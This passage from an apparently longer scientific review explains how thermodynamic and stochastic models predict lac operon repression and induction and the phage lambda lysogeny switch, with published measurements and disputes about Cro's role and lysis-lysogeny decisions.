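K_A and K_I are the inducer concentrations at which half the pockets are filled in the active and inactive shapes, and Δε_AI is the energy difference between the two shapes. Multiplying 2R in the fold-change formula by this fraction gives the gene's response to the inducer.

The response of a single strain cannot determine all three constants, because different combinations of them produce almost the same curve. Razo-Mejia and colleagues therefore took Δε_AI from earlier experiments without inducer, which gave 4.5 kT. They fitted K_A and K_I to one strain, with 260 heads and operator O2, and obtained 139 and 0.53 micromolar for the inducer IPTG. They took all other values unchanged from the earlier work.

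According to these values, about 99 per cent of the heads are active when there is no IPTG, and about one in 765 is active when there is plenty. In a cell with 22 heads and operator O1, adding IPTG should then raise the gene's output from 4.5 per cent of its maximum to about 97 per cent. With 1,740 heads, the few that remain active should keep the same gene from rising above about 31 per cent, however much IPTG the experimenter adds. An engineer who adds repressors to control a gene more tightly therefore also lowers the highest output it can reach.

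Razo-Mejia and colleagues combined six repressor counts with three operators to make 18 strains. They used one strain for the fit and the other 17 to test it, and they drew the predicted curves before taking the measurements. The measurements covered IPTG concentrations from zero to 5 millimolar and used a yellow fluorescent protein to track the gene's output. Overall, the predictions agreed very well with the data. Repeating the fit with each of the other strains hardly changed K_A and K_I.

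However, the measured curves for all the O3 strains and for the two highest repressor counts were systematically shifted away from the predictions. Razo-Mejia and colleagues suspected errors in the earlier estimates of binding energies and repressor counts. Letting these values vary in a fit to all 18 strains improved the agreement, but the O3 curves still differed in steepness from the calculated ones. An error in O3's binding energy would therefore not explain the whole discrepancy.

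### One set of numbers for every experiment

Once an experiment has fixed a constant, Phillips and colleagues keep that value in every later experiment to avoid the weakness Huxley saw in his own fitted equations. They also insist on using the same strains and growth conditions throughout, because measurements from different laboratories may disagree for reasons unrelated to the model.

The rule matters because the later experiments differ in kind from the earlier ones. In one series, cells carried extra copies of the gene, or decoy operators on plasmids that drew repressors away from it. Ozbudak and colleagues had used decoys to destroy the operon's memory, but here the aim was to calculate how much the gene's output would rise. The energies from the strains without decoys predicted the results, including abrupt changes in the slope of the curves. When Phillips and colleagues plotted all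 these measurements against an effective number of repressors, points from very different strains fell on a single line.

Phillips and colleagues take the binding energies as given, much as an engineer designs a bridge from the measured stiffness and strength of steel, and they admit that nobody can generally calculate these energies from first principles. A middle course is to learn how the energy depends on the DNA sequence. *Sort-Seq*, the method in *Mapping DNA sequence to transcription factor binding energy in vivo*, sorts cells carrying different operator mutants by their gene expression and then sequences their DNA. The results can be used to estimate how much each letter adds to the binding energy, and so to predict the energy of an operator that nobody has measured.

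The rule has been harder to satisfy for chance differences between cells, because the equilibrium weights do not determine how widely the number of RNA molecules varies. Calculating that variation also requires the rates at which repressors and polymerases arrive and leave. Phillips and colleagues inferred such rates from counts of RNA molecules in single cells, constraining them to agree with the binding energies. The calculated variation reproduces a clear difference between repressed and unrepressed promoters, but some discrepancies between promoters remain unexplained.

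### Back to the natural operon

The natural operon has three operators, and the DNA can form a loop between any two of them. Each operator can be free or occupied, which gives eight arrangements without loops. Loops between each pair, with the third operator free or occupied, add six more. That makes 14 states without counting the polymerase or the activator CRP, and each loop needs its own constant for the free energy needed to bend the DNA.

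According to *From adjacent activation in Escherichia coli and DNA cyclization to eukaryotic enhancers*, looping lets O2 and O3 strengthen the repression from O1 by a factor of 72 when the cell has its natural ten or so repressors. The effect almost vanishes in strains that overproduce LacI, which experimenters often used in the past. The weight of a loop made by one LacI molecule grows in proportion to the number of repressors, R, but the weight of two separate molecules on the same two operators grows as R². In those strains, the state with two molecules therefore outweighs the loop.

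Multiplying the formula's 22-fold repression at O1 by 72 gives about 1,600-fold repression for the natural operon, but Ozbudak and colleagues got about 170-fold when they fitted their model to the switching of normal cells. The gap may come from differences in strains, growth conditions or what the two numbers measure, and it illustrates why Phillips and colleagues refuse to mix values from different sources.

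Several groups have nevertheless calculated the effects of looping. *Analysis of In-Vivo LacR-Mediated Gene Repression* (Zhang, McEwen and colleagues, 2006) uses the mechanics of bending and twisting DNA to calculate how repression changes as the spacing between two operators goes from 58 to 156 letters. It reports excellent agreement with measurements in cells. *Ab initio thermodynamic modeling of distal multisite transcription regulation* (Saiz and Vilar, 2007) builds a thermodynamic model of several operators and loops from the properties of the molecules, and applies it to the lac operon. In 2013 Saiz and Vilar published a much wider exploration of the operon, covering 21 arrangements of operators and a 10,000-fold range of expression.

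These models differ from the bare formula in how much they rely on the data they are meant to explain. *Accurate prediction of gene expression by integration of DNA sequence statistics* (2010), for example, starts from the sequences of the three operators. It estimates each operator's binding energy from a statistical score for its sequence, and sets the conversion from score to energy by fitting part of the expression data. Its predictions for the remaining data are real predictions, but the binding energies aren't independent measurements.

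*Self-consistent theory of transcriptional control in complex regulatory architectures* explains unusually clearly where its numbers come from. It uses the same three operator energies as Razo-Mejia and colleagues. These came from earlier experiments, as did the free energy of the loop between O1 and O3 (9.1 kT) and the strength of CRP's binding. The free energy of the loop between O1 and O2 (7.6 kT) and the strength with which CRP favours the O1–O3 loop were fitted to the operon's own output, and independent experiments had not yet confirmed them.

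Mayo, Setty and colleagues (2006), in *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene*, measured how the lac promoter's output depends on its two regulators, LacI and CRP, which respond to lactose and glucose respectively. The natural promoter behaves like something between an AND gate, which needs both signals, and an OR gate, which needs either. The researchers also measured 12 variants with mutations in the binding sites. A few mutations were enough to turn the promoter into an almost pure AND gate or OR gate, or into a switch that responded to only one signal. One mathematical model fit all the variants, and the researchers used it to identify the kinds of response that such mutations could not produce.

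### From the test tube to the cell

If the parts have fixed properties, measurements on purified molecules should predict what happens in a cell, and sometimes they do. In the 1970s, biochemists measured how tightly LacI binds DNA fragments with and without the lac promoter, and the ratio of the two values could reproduce the fold-change in living cells. More recently, *In vitro transcription accurately predicts lac repressor phenotype in vivo* compared purified parts with cells by transcribing a gene in a test tube, because fits to data from living cells had yielded only combinations of the binding constants, not their individual values.

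Exact comparisons are rarer than these successes suggest. Razo-Mejia and colleagues could not usefully compare their K_A and K_I with earlier values because the earlier experiments left too much doubt about the number of repressors, or of gene copies, in each cell. The formula's approximation that polymerase rarely occupies the promoter can also fail in a test tube. *Broccoli aptamer allows quantitative transcription regulation studies in vitro* reports experiments that combined purified components with a short piece of DNA carrying a single O1 site next to a strong promoter. Repression occurred only when the O1 site was present, and IPTG relieved it. But polymerase occupied the strong promoter much of the time, so the fold-change also depended on the polymerase. If p were 10 in the worked example above, the full formula would give a fold-change of 0.34 instead of 0.045.

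Inside *E. coli* the approximation is safer. For lacUV5, the promoter that most of these studies use, it holds as long as a cell has no more than about 1,000 polymerases available. *Sort-Seq* cites a count of about 650 for the relevant component of the polymerase under its growth conditions.

### Does the promoter reach equilibrium?

Thermodynamic weights are strictly valid only in equilibrium, and a promoter is not in equilibrium because a polymerase that starts copying a gene leaves the promoter irreversibly. The weights are still a good approximation if polymerases bind and fall off many times for each one that starts copying, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

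Phillips and colleagues gave each step a rate and solved for the steady state without assuming equilibrium. The fold-change was 1/(1 + R/K), which depends on the number of repressors, R, exactly as before, but K now combines the repressor's rates with the polymerase's. The formula keeps this form because a promoter can enter the repressed state only from the empty state and leave it only by returning there. In the steady state, repressors must therefore bind as often as they leave, so the polymerase does not affect the ratio of repressed to empty promoters. If the polymerase seldom occupies the promoter, K is close to the repressor's ordinary binding constant.

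For simple repression, then, the equilibrium model can predict output correctly even if critics are right that the promoter is not at equilibrium, so good fits are not evidence that it is. This argument does not apply to every promoter. In the natural operon, a promoter can pass through a cycle of states as the polymerase, CRP and looping repressors bind and unbind. An irreversible step can drive it around the cycle in one direction, and equilibrium weights may then give the wrong answer.

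A separate reason to doubt the occupancy hypothesis is that several steps lie between the polymerase's binding and the finished RNA. If only occupancy matters, changing an operator's sequence should change only the number of repressors needed to reach a given level of repression. Phillips and colleagues think their results support the hypothesis for simple repression, but they note that other experiments, some on the lac operon, have called it into question. They recommend checking it in each system.

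The formula also describes only the steady state. Theorists are still working on how inducible circuits change over time. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2025) addresses this question, drawing on both the lac models and the work on the toggle switch.

### The four tests applied

Simple repression does well on the first test, the list of parts and connections, because experimenters removed whatever they did not want to include. Patterson and colleagues found that the list for the natural operon is still incomplete.

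The second test is whether outputs can be calculated from independently measured values. Simple repression passes if the values only need to come from a different experiment, since the repressor counts come from immunoblots and the energies from other strains. It passes less clearly if they must come from a different kind of measurement. Modellers still fit some of the natural operon's values to its output.

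The thermodynamic model is strongest at predicting the effects of new interventions. Besides the 17 strains and the decoys, it has also worked for mutated repressors. In *Predictive Shifts in Free Energy Couple Mutations To Their Phenotypic Consequences*, researchers mutated either the part of LacI that binds DNA or the part that binds the inducer. Mutations in the DNA-binding part changed only the DNA-binding energy, and mutations in the inducer-binding part changed only the constants for the inducer. From the single mutants, the researchers could accurately predict how repressors with one mutation of each kind would respond to IPTG. These predictions depend on the two parts of the protein being almost independent of each other.

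For the fourth test, engineers have rebuilt the behaviour from parts whose strengths they chose. *Tuning Promoter Strength through RNA Polymerase Binding Site Design in Escherichia coli* describes promoters with designed polymerase sites next to an O2 operator. It calculates both the absolute level of expression and the fold-change for different promoter strengths and numbers of LacI, with no new constants. *Multiplexed characterization of rationally designed promoter architectures deconstructs combinatorial logic* covers a larger set of 1,493 lacUV5 variants. Its model reached an r² of 0.79, leaving about a fifth of the variation in expression unexplained. With constants fitted to 5 per cent of the library, the model could still predict the other 95 per cent.

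## How does phage lambda stay dormant, and what makes it switch?

Esther Lederberg discovered phage lambda around 1949, when she mixed ordinary *E. coli* K12 with cells she had treated with ultraviolet light. The growth of the treated cells looked "nibbled and plaqued" (Cortes, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *From Bench to Keyboard and Back Again*). K12 carries the virus's DNA in its chromosome, where it does no visible harm and makes the cell immune to further infection. The ultraviolet light had driven the virus out of the treated cells, so the phage could infect them again.

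Biologists call the dormant virus a prophage and the cell that carries it a lysogen. Whether an infecting phage becomes dormant depends on a larger network of genes, but a circuit of just two genes then keeps it dormant. *Decision Making by Temperate Phages* (Golding, Coleman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a lysogen switches to lysis by itself less than once in a million cell doublings. Yet almost every lysogen in a culture switches when something damages the cells' DNA.

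### Three binding sites between two genes

The two genes, cI and cro, lie side by side, point in opposite directions, and encode the repressors CI and Cro. The right operator region, OR, lies between them and packs two promoters and three repressor-binding sites into about 100 DNA letters (Michalowski, Short and Little, 2004, *Sequence Tolerance of the Phage λ PRM Promoter*). RNA polymerase transcribes cro and then genes needed for lysis from the promoter PR, and transcribes cI in the other direction from the promoter PRM.

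The sites OR1, OR2 and OR3 are each 17 letters long, with gaps of 6 and 7 letters between them, according to *Dynamics of gene regulatory networks and their dependence on network topology*. PR overlaps OR1 and OR2, while PRM overlaps OR2 and OR3. CI and Cro both bind to all three sites as dimers (pairs of molecules), but they fill them in different orders. Aurell, Brown and colleagues compiled the energies below in *Stability Puzzles in Phage λ* from experiments on purified molecules. A more negative number means tighter binding, and at 37°C a difference of 1.4 kcal/mol changes the binding about tenfold.

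| Site | CI dimer (kcal/mol) | Cro dimer (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 | −12.5 | −14.4 |
| OR2 | −10.5 | −13.1 |
| OR3 | −9.5 | −15.5 |

CI binds OR1 most tightly. On their own, CI dimers would have to be about 25 times more concentrated to fill OR2 as well as they fill OR1, but a dimer on OR1 helps hold another on OR2. This cooperativity adds 2.7 kcal/mol of binding energy, which makes the doubly occupied state about 80 times more likely. With both sites occupied, the polymerase cannot reach PR, and the lytic genes stay off.

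The CI dimer on OR2 also activates CI's own gene by helping the polymerase at PRM start copying cI about 11 times as often. If CI becomes too abundant, it also fills OR3 and blocks PRM, so production falls. These opposing effects hold a lysogen at roughly 200 molecules of CI.

Cro binds OR3 about six times as tightly as OR1 and 50 times as tightly as OR2, so it first blocks PRM and stops the production of CI. At higher concentrations it also fills the other two sites and reduces its own production. Each protein represses the other's gene, as in the engineered toggle, but here the two compete for the same DNA.

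Aurell and colleagues used the energies to calculate how often each arrangement occurs in a cell with 200 CI molecules and no Cro. CI occupies OR1 and OR2 but not OR3 for 59 per cent of the time, and all three sites for 40 per cent. PR is free for about 0.007 per cent of the time. If we remove the cooperative energy from the calculation but keep the concentration of free CI dimers unchanged, PR is free for about 0.5 per cent of the time, or some 60 times as often.

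### A loop to the left operator

The phage has a second set of three sites, called the left operator or OL, a few thousand letters away. It controls another early promoter, PL, which CI also represses. CI dimers on the two operators bind each other and pull the DNA between them into a loop, much as a single LacI molecule does in the lac operon. The loop helps CI repress PR and PL more strongly.

The loop also helps CI limit its own production. It brings the third left site, OL3, close to OR3, so CI dimers on these two weak sites can hold each other in place. In experiments, CI repressed PRM at the concentrations found in lysogens only when OL was present. The 40 per cent occupancy of OR3 calculated above is therefore probably too high for a right operator on its own. One reason may be that CI also sticks to the rest of the chromosome. When Aurell and colleagues allowed for this, the calculated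 occupancy fell below 20 per cent.

### How DNA damage ends dormancy

A prophage that stayed silent in a dying cell would die with it. Lambda escapes by using the cell's SOS response to DNA damage. Damage causes single-stranded DNA to build up, and the protein RecA binds to it and becomes active. Active RecA makes a bacterial repressor called LexA cut itself in two, which turns on the cell's repair genes, and it makes CI cut itself in the same way.

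As the amount of intact CI falls, OR1 and OR2 tend to empty together, because the CI dimers bound there help hold each other in place. The polymerase can then transcribe cro and the lytic genes from PR. The response depends steeply on the amount of damage. *Global analysis of host response to induction of a latent bacteriophage* gives a set point of 5 joules of ultraviolet light per square metre for normal lysogens, and about 80 per cent of prophages switch at 10 joules.

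In the textbook account, Cro then makes the change irreversible by binding OR3 and shutting off cI. Golding and colleagues still describe induction this way, although biologists have argued about this step for years.

### What the first models calculated

Ackers, Johnson and Shea (1982), in *Quantitative model for gene regulation by lambda phage repressor*, used data from experiments in which an enzyme cuts purified DNA everywhere except where a protein covers it. Adding different amounts of CI shows how much is needed to protect each site. From these results, they estimated the binding energy of every site and the cooperativity between neighbouring sites, then calculated how far CI would repress each promoter. At the CI concentration in a lysogen, the model predicted that PR would be almost completely off and PRM highly active.

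This passes the second test more strictly than simple repression in the lac operon did. Ackers and colleagues calculated gene regulation from the binding of purified proteins, whereas Garcia and Phillips had to infer LacI's binding energies from gene expression in living cells.

Shea and Ackers (1985), in *The OR control system of bacteriophage lambda*, added Cro, the polymerase, the synthesis of CI and Cro, and the destruction of CI through RecA. They used one set of equations for the probability of each arrangement of proteins on the DNA, and another for how these arrangements change the amounts of CI and Cro over time. With independently measured constants, the model stayed lysogenic when CI was intact and switched when RecA destroyed it. It also reproduced how Cro limits its own production.

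Shea and Ackers then used the model to work out what each feature contributed. Cooperativity mainly kept the lysogenic state stable despite small changes in the amount of CI. CI's activation of its own gene made the output of PRM rise to a peak and then fall as CI increased, while PR could still change in a single step.

This doesn't explain how long dormancy lasts, because the model, like the toggle equations, follows average amounts and leaves out chance. Explaining how rarely chance makes a real lysogen switch turned out to be much harder.

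### The rate of spontaneous switching

Experimenters measure spontaneous switching in bacteria without the recA gene, so that DNA damage cannot destroy CI. Little, Shepley and Wert (1999) estimated that 400 cells per billion switched in each generation. Aurell and colleagues repeated the measurement in another strain and got between 35 and 60 per billion. Little then found that about 99 per cent of the phages responsible were mutants with a weakened PRM promoter. He put the rate for the normal phage at no more than 2 per billion.

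At 34 minutes per generation, this is an average wait of more than 30,000 years. A prophage is more likely to lose its dormancy through a mutation in cI than through a chance failure of the switch. *Cooperativity leads to temporally-correlated fluctuations in the bacteriophage lambda genetic switch* also puts the duration of dormancy at hundreds of millions of generations. Yet half of the CI dimers bound to OR1 at any moment leave within 34 seconds, at least in a test tube at 22°C.

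Aurell and colleagues tried to explain how molecular events that take seconds could produce dormancy that lasts millennia. They first considered a model in which a single transcription of cro was enough to cause lysis, and found that dormancy would last only a few generations. PR is free very rarely, but over enough generations a polymerase will almost certainly bind there and transcribe cro.

Their full model therefore let a cell recover. Each transcript of cI yields about one protein, so CI accumulates steadily, but each transcript of cro yields about 20, so Cro is made in bursts. Cro breaks down with a half-life of about an hour, and it also sticks to DNA all over the chromosome, which leaves less of it for OR3. When the simulated cell divides, each molecule goes to one of the two daughters at random. To switch, a cell has to produce bursts of Cro in about three to five successive generations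 while CI drops to around 20 molecules.

The switch flips only after several unlikely events in a row, which makes it very stable but also makes the calculated switching rate extremely sensitive to the model's parameters. In the model, doubling Cro's half-life raised the rate about 12-fold, doubling the rate at which polymerase starts from PR raised it about 200-fold, and doubling the number of Cro molecules per transcript raised it about 14,000-fold. Nobody had measured these quantities in the cell precisely enough for the model to predict the switching rate.

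Aurell and colleagues instead adjusted two production rates until the model gave 200 CI molecules and about 2 switches per billion generations. The adjusted values were within the range of laboratory measurements, which shows that the known parts could produce such a stable switch. But because they had fitted the rates to the observed stability, they needed a different phage to test the model.

### Rearranging the operator

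Little, Shepley and Wert (1999) had already made suitable mutants by altering OR so that two of its sites had the same sequence. The normal order, reading from OR3 to OR1, is 3-2-1. In the 1-2-1 mutant, the sequence of OR1 replaced that of OR3, and in the 3-2-3 mutant, the sequence of OR3 replaced that of OR1. Both mutants formed stable lysogens, although either change should have ruined the switch if it depended on the finely graded order in which CI and Cro fill the sites.

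The model of Aurell and colleagues instead predicted that, with the values that suited the normal phage, each mutant lysogen would break down more than once in ten generations. In the model, the 1-2-1 mutant has too little CI because CI binds too tightly next to its own gene and shuts off its production early. The 3-2-3 mutant makes too much Cro because CI binds too weakly over PR.

Reducing the strength of PR tenfold in the model stabilised 1-2-1, and reducing it a hundredfold stabilised 3-2-3 as well. But the normal phage then became far more stable than it is in experiments. No choice of values for Cro and the promoters reproduced all three phages at once. The model did correctly make 1-2-1 the more stable mutant, and its CI levels for the two mutants, about 15–20 and 50–60 per cent of normal, were similar to Little's measurements.

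Aurell and colleagues concluded that something outside OR must help to stabilise the lysogen. Their candidates included a loop between the left and right operators and the possibility that Cro never blocks PRM completely. They cited an experiment with two CI operators on a plasmid, in which binding across the gap between them increased the repression of PR fourfold. Later work confirmed that the natural phage forms such a loop, which makes it the strongest candidate. However, a loop that stabilises the mutants would also have to leave the normal phage's calculated rate unchanged.

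Others suspected the measurements rather than the list of parts. *Towards the Understanding of Stability Puzzles in Phage λ* argues that constants measured in the test tube may differ from those in the cell, and that the escape rate can depend exponentially on some of them. This is plausible, because in the calculations of Aurell and colleagues, a change of 0.5 kcal/mol in CI's binding to OR1 and OR2 makes PR free about five times less often. If switching takes three to five separate bursts of Cro, such a change could alter the rate by a factor of a hundred to a few thousand. But a modeller who adjusts the constants to match the observed stability no longer has independent values, and so gives up the second test to pass the third.

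Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2005), in *Efficiency, Robustness and Stochasticity of Gene Regulatory Networks in Systems Biology*, describe the stability puzzle as the difficulty of reconstructing the robustness that biologists observe from known experimental values. Some of the confusion is over the word "robust". *Probabilistic and Flux Landscapes of the Phage λ Genetic Switch* (2012) points out that Little's group used it for a switch that survived mutations, while some modellers used it for a lysogen that resisted random fluctuations. A model can have one property without the other. Even with the two meanings separated, the 2012 paper concludes that the puzzle is "still puzzling".

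Little's group also disabled other features of the circuit. *Positive Autoregulation of cI Is a Dispensable Feature of the Phage λ* (Michalowski and Little, 2005) reports that the phage can show qualitatively normal behavior even when CI doesn't activate its own gene. A 2007 paper by Babic and Little, listed in the grants database Grantome, reports a variant of the phage that can do without cooperative binding. Shea and Ackers had worked out the roles of both features, and a reader of the textbook diagram could easily have thought both were essential. Their calculations may still be right about the normal phage, since a feature can make a switch steadier or sharper without being necessary for it to work.

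### Does the switch need Cro?

The dispute over Cro concerns only its repression of cI from OR3 as a lysogen leaves dormancy. Its importance once lysis is under way is not disputed. *Host responses influence on the induction of lambda prophage* notes that Cro partly represses PL and PR and that efficient lytic growth requires it.

The early evidence for the textbook role came from phages with OR3 mutations that weakened Cro's repression of PRM. Ultraviolet light induced them poorly, as expected if Cro had to shut off cI. But CI also binds OR3 to limit its own production, and the mutations disrupted that too. As a result, the mutant lysogens contained about three times the normal amount of CI, which alone was enough to make them hard to induce.

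Svenningsen and colleagues (2005) then found that Cro had little effect on how PR came back on after CI was gone. Atsumi and Little (2006) replaced Cro with a form of the lac repressor and added lac operators to the phage. The new repressor could act on the lytic promoters but not on PRM, and the experimenters could control its strength with an inducer. The phages could still switch to lysis, and Atsumi and Little concluded that Cro's repression of cI is not needed for lytic development and at most modulates it. Their paper *A synthetic phage λ regulatory circuit* describes a related set of altered phages.

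Defenders of Cro objected to both methods. Svenningsen's group had used a CI protein that stops working when heated. Heat also disables any new CI the cell makes, so the experiment could hardly show whether Cro needs to block CI production. Atsumi and Little's phages differed from the natural one in many ways, so their circuits might work differently.

In 2007 other biologists changed the binding sites more subtly, weakening Cro's repression of PRM but leaving CI's control almost intact. The phages developed nearly normally after infection, but as prophages they switched poorly after ultraviolet treatment because the cells kept making CI. This is the most direct evidence for Cro's textbook role, since it avoids the flaw in the early experiments. More recent experiments suggest that Cro also acts sooner, stimulating the lytic promoters at low levels while a little CI is still present, and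 that it shuts off cI only at higher levels.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Atsumi and Little showed that a lambda-like phage can switch without this repression, while experiments with subtler mutants showed that the natural phage switches much better with it. The second result matters more for explaining lambda itself.

### Four tests of the dormancy switch

The list of parts is long and well supported, but it has changed recently. Biologists studied the right operator for decades before they understood that the distant left operator controls how much CI a lysogen makes. Golding and colleagues write that experiments are still revealing new features, such as the effect on the loop when transcription twists the DNA.

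Calculations from independent values predict promoter activity well. Golding and colleagues show a thermodynamic model, with CI bound at both operators, that predicts how PRM's activity depends on the amount of CI and agrees with measurements in individual cells. The rate of spontaneous switching is harder to calculate because it depends so steeply on constants that nobody knows precisely. Even an accurate rate would give only the probability that a lysogen will switch. Golding and colleagues report a widespread belief that nobody can predict which of a million lysogens will switch next, but they suggest that studies of lambda may yet challenge this view by revealing hidden differences that influence the outcome or even determine it completely.

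The clearest failure to predict the effects of new interventions was with Little's rearranged operators. Bednarz, Halliday and colleagues (2014) ran a more successful test in *Revisiting Bistability in the Lysis/Lysogeny Circuit of Bacteriophage Lambda*, which asked whether lambda is bistable at all. Lysis kills the cell, so a brief departure from lysogeny might be enough to cause it, without a second stable state.

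To find out, they moved cI, cro and the right operator into the chromosome of *E. coli*, at the site of the lac operon. Without the rest of the phage, the cells could not lyse. A red fluorescent protein tracked transcription of cI, and a green one tracked transcription of cro. The cells made a heat-sensitive CI, so raising the temperature reduced the fraction of CI that worked.

Between about 35.5°C and 36.5°C, the cells' colour depended on their history. Cells that started cool stayed mostly red and cells that started warm stayed mostly green, as the model predicted from the measured response of PRM to CI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers drew the response curve from the same measurements they compared with the predictions. Their prediction of timing is stronger evidence. When they moved red cells from 30°C to temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, the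 cells turned green after a delay and then at a constant rate, and a model with chance fluctuations matched both the delay and the rate. However, these cells switched much faster than natural lysogens do, and they lacked the left operator and therefore the loop.

The same strain partly meets the fourth test, since a small piece of the phage was enough to give two lasting states in a cell without the virus. But the researchers moved that piece intact, which is less informative than assembling it from separate parts. *Linking molecular mechanisms to their evolutionary consequences* describes a more piecemeal reconstruction, with PR on a plasmid, OR3 and PRM removed, and CI under the experimenter's control, but this system reproduces only the repression of one promoter and has no memory. Atsumi and Little came closest to building a new switch with lambda's behaviour. They altered the phage's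 own circuit and used genetic selection to find versions that worked, so they did not have to calculate beforehand how strong each part should be.

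## Can we predict whether an infecting phage lambda kills the cell?

The fate of an established lysogen, a cell carrying dormant lambda, is easy to predict because the phage almost never leaves dormancy unless something damages the cell's DNA. The fate of a newly infected cell is much harder to predict. When one phage infects each of many genetically identical *E. coli* cells, about one cell becomes a lysogen for every two that burst. Biologists call this the phage's "decision", meaning only that a network of genes ends up in one of two states. The network includes CI and Cro, the repressors that govern dormancy, but several other phage genes and some of the bacterium's own enzymes also affect the outcome.

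### One set of early genes, two fates

Once lambda's DNA is inside the cell, RNA polymerase starts copying it from the promoters PL and PR. Sequences called terminators soon stop most polymerases, so at first PL yields the protein N and PR yields mainly Cro. N lets later polymerases read through the terminators and reach the next genes. Some polymerases get through even without N, because the terminator beyond cro is only about 50 per cent efficient, according to *Determination of Cell Fate Selection During Phage Lambda Infection* (St-Pierre, 2009).

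Some of the next genes serve lysis and others lysogeny. The proteins O and P copy the phage's DNA. Q lets the polymerase read past another terminator into the genes that build new phages and burst the cell. CII is an activator that favours lysogeny in three ways. It turns on cI from a promoter called PRE, which supplies the first CI before PRM takes over. It turns on the gene for integrase, the enzyme that inserts the phage's DNA into the chromosome. It also causes the polymerase to make an RNA complementary to Q's messenger RNA, which reduces production of Q.

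FtsH, an enzyme in the bacterium's membrane, quickly destroys CII. The phage protein CIII is thought to protect CII by giving FtsH something else to digest. The outcome of an infection is therefore sensitive to the state of the host. At low temperatures, for example, cells contain less FtsH, CII is more stable, and more infections end in lysogeny.

Knowing which genes are on early in infection isn't enough to predict whether the cell will burst or survive, because early gene activity looks much the same in both cases. The genes for CII, O, P and Q lie one after another downstream of PR, so the polymerase copies genes for both fates in a single pass. Transcription of cII lasts about 15 minutes in either case. According to Golding and colleagues, the outcome depends on the exact timing and on the highest level that CII reaches.

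### A rule of two

Long before biologists could watch single infections, they knew that lysogeny becomes more common at a higher multiplicity of infection (MOI), the number of phages that infect the same cell. In a typical experiment, they mix bacteria with different amounts of a phage that carries an antibiotic-resistance gene, then add the antibiotic and count the surviving cells, which are lysogens.

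Phages land on cells at random, so a mixture with an average of one phage per cell contains cells with none, one, two or more. If the average is M, the fraction of cells with at least two phages is 1 − e^(−M)·(1 + M). This is about 0.5 per cent when M is 0.1 and 1.8 per cent when M is 0.2, so doubling a small dose of phage almost quadruples the number of cells with at least two. Golding and colleagues show bulk data that follow this curve, as if one phage always led to lysis and two or more always led to lysogeny.

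The usual explanation for such a rule is that several phages in one cell are a sign that phages outnumber bacteria nearby. New phages would then find few cells to infect, so dormancy is the better strategy. Phage P1 is reportedly an exception, forming lysogens at the same rate whatever the MOI.

### Chance or cell size?

Identical cells infected with the same number of phages can meet different fates, contrary to the rule of two. In *Stochastic kinetic analysis of developmental pathway bifurcation in phage lambda-infected Escherichia coli*, Arkin, Ross and McAdams (1998) attributed the difference to chance. When two regulatory proteins compete at low concentrations, random variation in their production can lead one cell to die and an identical cell to survive. The paper made lambda the standard example of a cell fate that depends on molecular noise.

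Golding (2018), in *Infection by bacteriophage lambda*, objects that this conclusion came from computer simulations, not experiments. The simulations relied on many ad hoc assumptions, and a model without randomness could explain the data available at the time equally well. Arkin and colleagues had shown that noise could split a population, but not that it was the reason real cells differed.

St-Pierre and Endy (2008), in *Determination of cell fate selection during phage lambda infection*, looked for differences between cells that existed before the phage arrived. St-Pierre's thesis on the same work describes how he sorted bacteria by size in a centrifuge before infecting them. Small cells tended to become lysogens, while large cells tended to burst. He found the same pattern by following individual cells under a microscope. Greater stress in the small cells does not seem to explain the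 pattern, because a fluorescent reporter of the stress caused by crowding and starvation did not track cell size, and size also predicted fate in fast-growing cultures.

Cell size probably matters because one phage genome produces a higher concentration of its proteins in a small cell than in a large one. Some of the apparent randomness therefore came from differences in cell size that nobody had been measuring. But size only changed the odds, and cells of the same size could still meet different fates.

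### Does each phage take its own path?

Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, made phages with fluorescent coats so that they could count how many landed on each cell. Many new fluorescent phages in a cell indicated lysis, and a red protein made from the PRE promoter indicated lysogeny. Of 1,394 cells on which phages landed, 75 per cent went into lysis or lysogeny, 15 per cent stopped growing, and 10 per cent grew normally. The last group reflects phages that failed to infect, as about 23 per cent of those that landed did.

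Lysogeny rose gradually with the number of phages, with no jump at two. With a single phage, 33 to 37 per cent of the cells that committed to lysis or lysogeny became lysogens, depending on where the phage landed. This is hard to reconcile with the bulk rule. Single infections vastly outnumber double ones in a dilute mixture, so if a third of single infections led to lysogeny, doubling the phage would only double the number of lysogens. Differences in strains and growth conditions may explain the mismatch, but no single rule can fit both sets of results.

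If only the concentration of phage genomes mattered, two phages in a long cell should act like one phage in a cell half as long. They did not. Zeng and colleagues got a much better fit by assuming that each phage independently takes a lytic or a lysogenic path, and that the cell becomes a lysogen only if all of them take the lysogenic one. If m is the number of phages, l the cell's length and f₁ the chance that one phage takes the lysogenic path, the chance of lysogeny is

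f = [f₁(m/l)]^m

They fitted f₁ with the function x^2.07 / (1.17^2.07 + x^2.07), where x is m/l and l is the cell's length relative to the median. For a cell of median length, this gives the following probabilities.

| Phages in the cell | One phage takes the lysogenic path | All of them do, so the cell survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

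The middle column rises steeply, but the last column rises more slowly because every phage must agree on lysogeny. A cell of twice the median length with two phages has the same phage concentration as a median cell with one, but the formula gives it only an 18 per cent chance of lysogeny. Across the whole data set, the formula's squared error was a third as large as that of a model based on concentration alone.

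Zeng and colleagues then tested two consequences. If one lytic phage can override the others, some cells infected by several phages should burst even though other phages inside them had begun the lysogenic programme. As expected, bursting cells often showed PRE activity when several phages had infected them and hardly any when only one had. The team also infected bacteria with a defective dnaJ gene, in which lambda replicates poorly. They reasoned that a weakened lytic pathway might no longer override the lysogenic one, so a single lysogenic phage would be enough to keep the cell from bursting. None of these bacteria that burst showed PRE activity, which fits that idea, although the test included only 34 such cells.

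It is unclear how phages in the same cell could reach separate decisions. Proteins spread through a bacterium within seconds, so the phages should soon be exposed to the same mixture of CI, CII and Cro. Zeng and colleagues suggested that a burst of transcription from one genome might tip the whole cell towards lysis, or that key molecules might stay near the genome that produced them. Golding and colleagues show a cell ten minutes after infection in which one of four phage genomes was transcribing cro and two others were transcribing cI. This snapshot shows that genomes in one cell can behave differently, but not that each has settled on a fate.

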